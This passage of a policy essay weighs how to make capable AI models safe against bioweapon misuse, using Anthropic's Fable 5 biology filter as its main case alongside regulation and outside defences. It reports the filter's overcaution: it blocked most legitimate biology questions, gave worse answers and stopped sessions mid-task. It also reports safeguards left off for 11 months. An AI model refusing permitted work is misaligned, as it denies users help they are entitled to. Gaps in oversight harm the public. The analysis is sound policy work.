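A developer can lower q by blocking more requests, but this also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that stopped almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a more precise filter would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. The earlier launch benefited people with no interest in biology, but those who wanted to understand a symptom or a laboratory result got worse answers. *Access versus catastrophe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

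The August update reduced these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, retrained it and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. The company therefore judged that most of the requests the first version diverted had been safe to answer. The 85% figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new version misses, which matters more for the safety case.

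Professional biologists gained much less from the update. Fable still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company also sees these fields as the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists access to several models with looser safeguards.

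The weaker model has changed too. In June, Fable passed biology questions to Opus 4.8, but by August it was passing them to Opus 5, the model that drafted the grant application in an hour. Anthropic says Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable can. Still, v may rise whenever the company upgrades the weaker model, so each upgrade needs its own evidence.

In its February report, Anthropic wrote that blocking every use relevant to novel weapons could seriously harm society by holding back beneficial research. It wasn't clear to the company that any approach whose benefits outweighed its harms could bring the risk to a very low level.

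### Waiting for proof of inability

This record offers a good deal of support for the view that developers should withhold a model until they prove it incapable. Anthropic probably publishes more about its safeguards than any other developer, yet for 11 months it didn't know that they were off for 50,000 people. Inability is the only protection that still works when a setting is wrong, an employee is dishonest or a copy is stolen. A company also can't undo a pandemic the way it can correct most product faults after the first injuries. Waiting also does less harm than it may seem to, because people keep the models they already have and a delayed medicine may still arrive.

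A supporter of this position would have to concede that proof of inability probably won't be found for general-purpose models as capable as today's. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, so more testing would not show that it is incapable. In practice, the policy would prohibit such models, even for vaccine research, until someone could build one without the dangerous abilities. It would also have to define substantial help, since any useful model will give some help.

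Withholding a model from the public doesn't protect against theft either. Anthropic's unreleased internal model already exists and could be stolen. A consistent version of the policy would therefore have to apply before training, when there is no model to test. It would also have to apply in every country that can train such a model, because attackers could otherwise use one from a developer that didn't wait.

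### Accepting a low risk

Other industries don't have to prove that their products are incapable of causing harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace risks, treats a one in 10,000 annual chance of death as roughly the most an industry may impose on a member of the public. It regards about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

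Applying this approach to AI means counting the people a model could help as well as those it could harm. A regulator who accepts no risk of a weapon also gives up treatments that the same biology could produce, and some patients will die waiting for them. The approach still works when a model is plainly capable, because filters, vetting and security can count in its favor. This gives developers a reason to improve those measures, whereas better safeguards would not change a capable model's result on a test of inability.

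Supporters of such claims have to concede that nobody has a reliable figure for the risk. According to thezvi, the August Risk Report estimates that, for novel weapons, a given threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding, and the resulting weapon has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used or accidentally released. Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each actor. With ten such actors, the total would be between about one in 20,000 and one in 50 per decade, which matches the range thezvi gives for the overall estimates.

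The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and thezvi thinks even the top is too low. The top is 0.2% a year, which is 20,000 times the illustrative limit in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, one in ten million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's estimate seems to cover the whole risk of such a catastrophe and not just the part that AI adds. The February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A 0.2% annual risk of a loss that size has an expected cost of $32 billion a year.

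Airlines and chemical plants have long accident records, and outside regulators decide how much risk is tolerable. AI developers mostly set their own limits and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. Anyone who relies on the comparison with other industries should also want AI developers to face outside regulators and independent inspections.

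### Defences outside the model

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on how and where people use a model, so testing the model alone cannot establish it. For example, a model that writes a polite business email lacks the information to determine whether the sender will use it for fraud. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes, and they want most defences placed where attackers have to act. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes a broader case for resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

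Defenses against weapons of mass destruction include controlling dangerous materials, having companies that make DNA to order check both the orders and the customers, detecting outbreaks early, and producing vaccines quickly. These measures work the same way whether an attacker uses Claude, a stolen model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Disease surveillance and vaccines also protect against natural epidemics.

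The earlier rough model of a weapons project shows why better controls on what a group needs besides knowledge can be so effective. In its first example, an AI system raised a group's chance of success from 2% to 18%, an uplift of 16 percentage points. If better controls halve the group's chance of obtaining everything it needs besides knowledge, the uplift falls to 8 points. The uplift from every other AI system also halves, which no single developer's filter can achieve.

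Even if safety is not a property of the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, capability still is. Replacing a weak model with a strong one can raise the risk even when the user, the laboratory and the law stay the same. They partly accept this, since they want red-teaming to give early warning of new threats. The defences also have gaps and take time to build. Checking DNA orders does nothing about chemical weapons, and a vaccine programme takes much longer than the two months between recent model releases. Anthropic's February report describes robust defences against chemical and biological weapons as hard to build, unlike defences against cyberattacks. Until such defences exist, this position does little to help a regulator decide whether to allow a new model.

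### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to help demonstrate compliance, lists CBRN weapons among the risks that signatories must analyse. Each signatory has to define its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Showing that a model is incapable of assisting weapons development is therefore one way to comply, but a signatory can also count its safeguards when judging the remaining risk.

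California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. These risks include a model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The law excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from sources other than AI models, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one.

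SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. For misuse, however, it mostly defines these as harm that has already happened, so the requirement probably wouldn't cover filters that had been off for 11 months without any known injury. A safeguard-based argument depends on finding such failures before they cause harm, so this gap is a weakness in a law that otherwise suits the argument fairly well.

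The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against unintended system access. None of these accounts mentions a commitment to prove that a model lacks a capability.

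Independent audits could strengthen a safeguard-based argument if the auditors check that filters and logging run on all of a company's traffic, including its contractors'.
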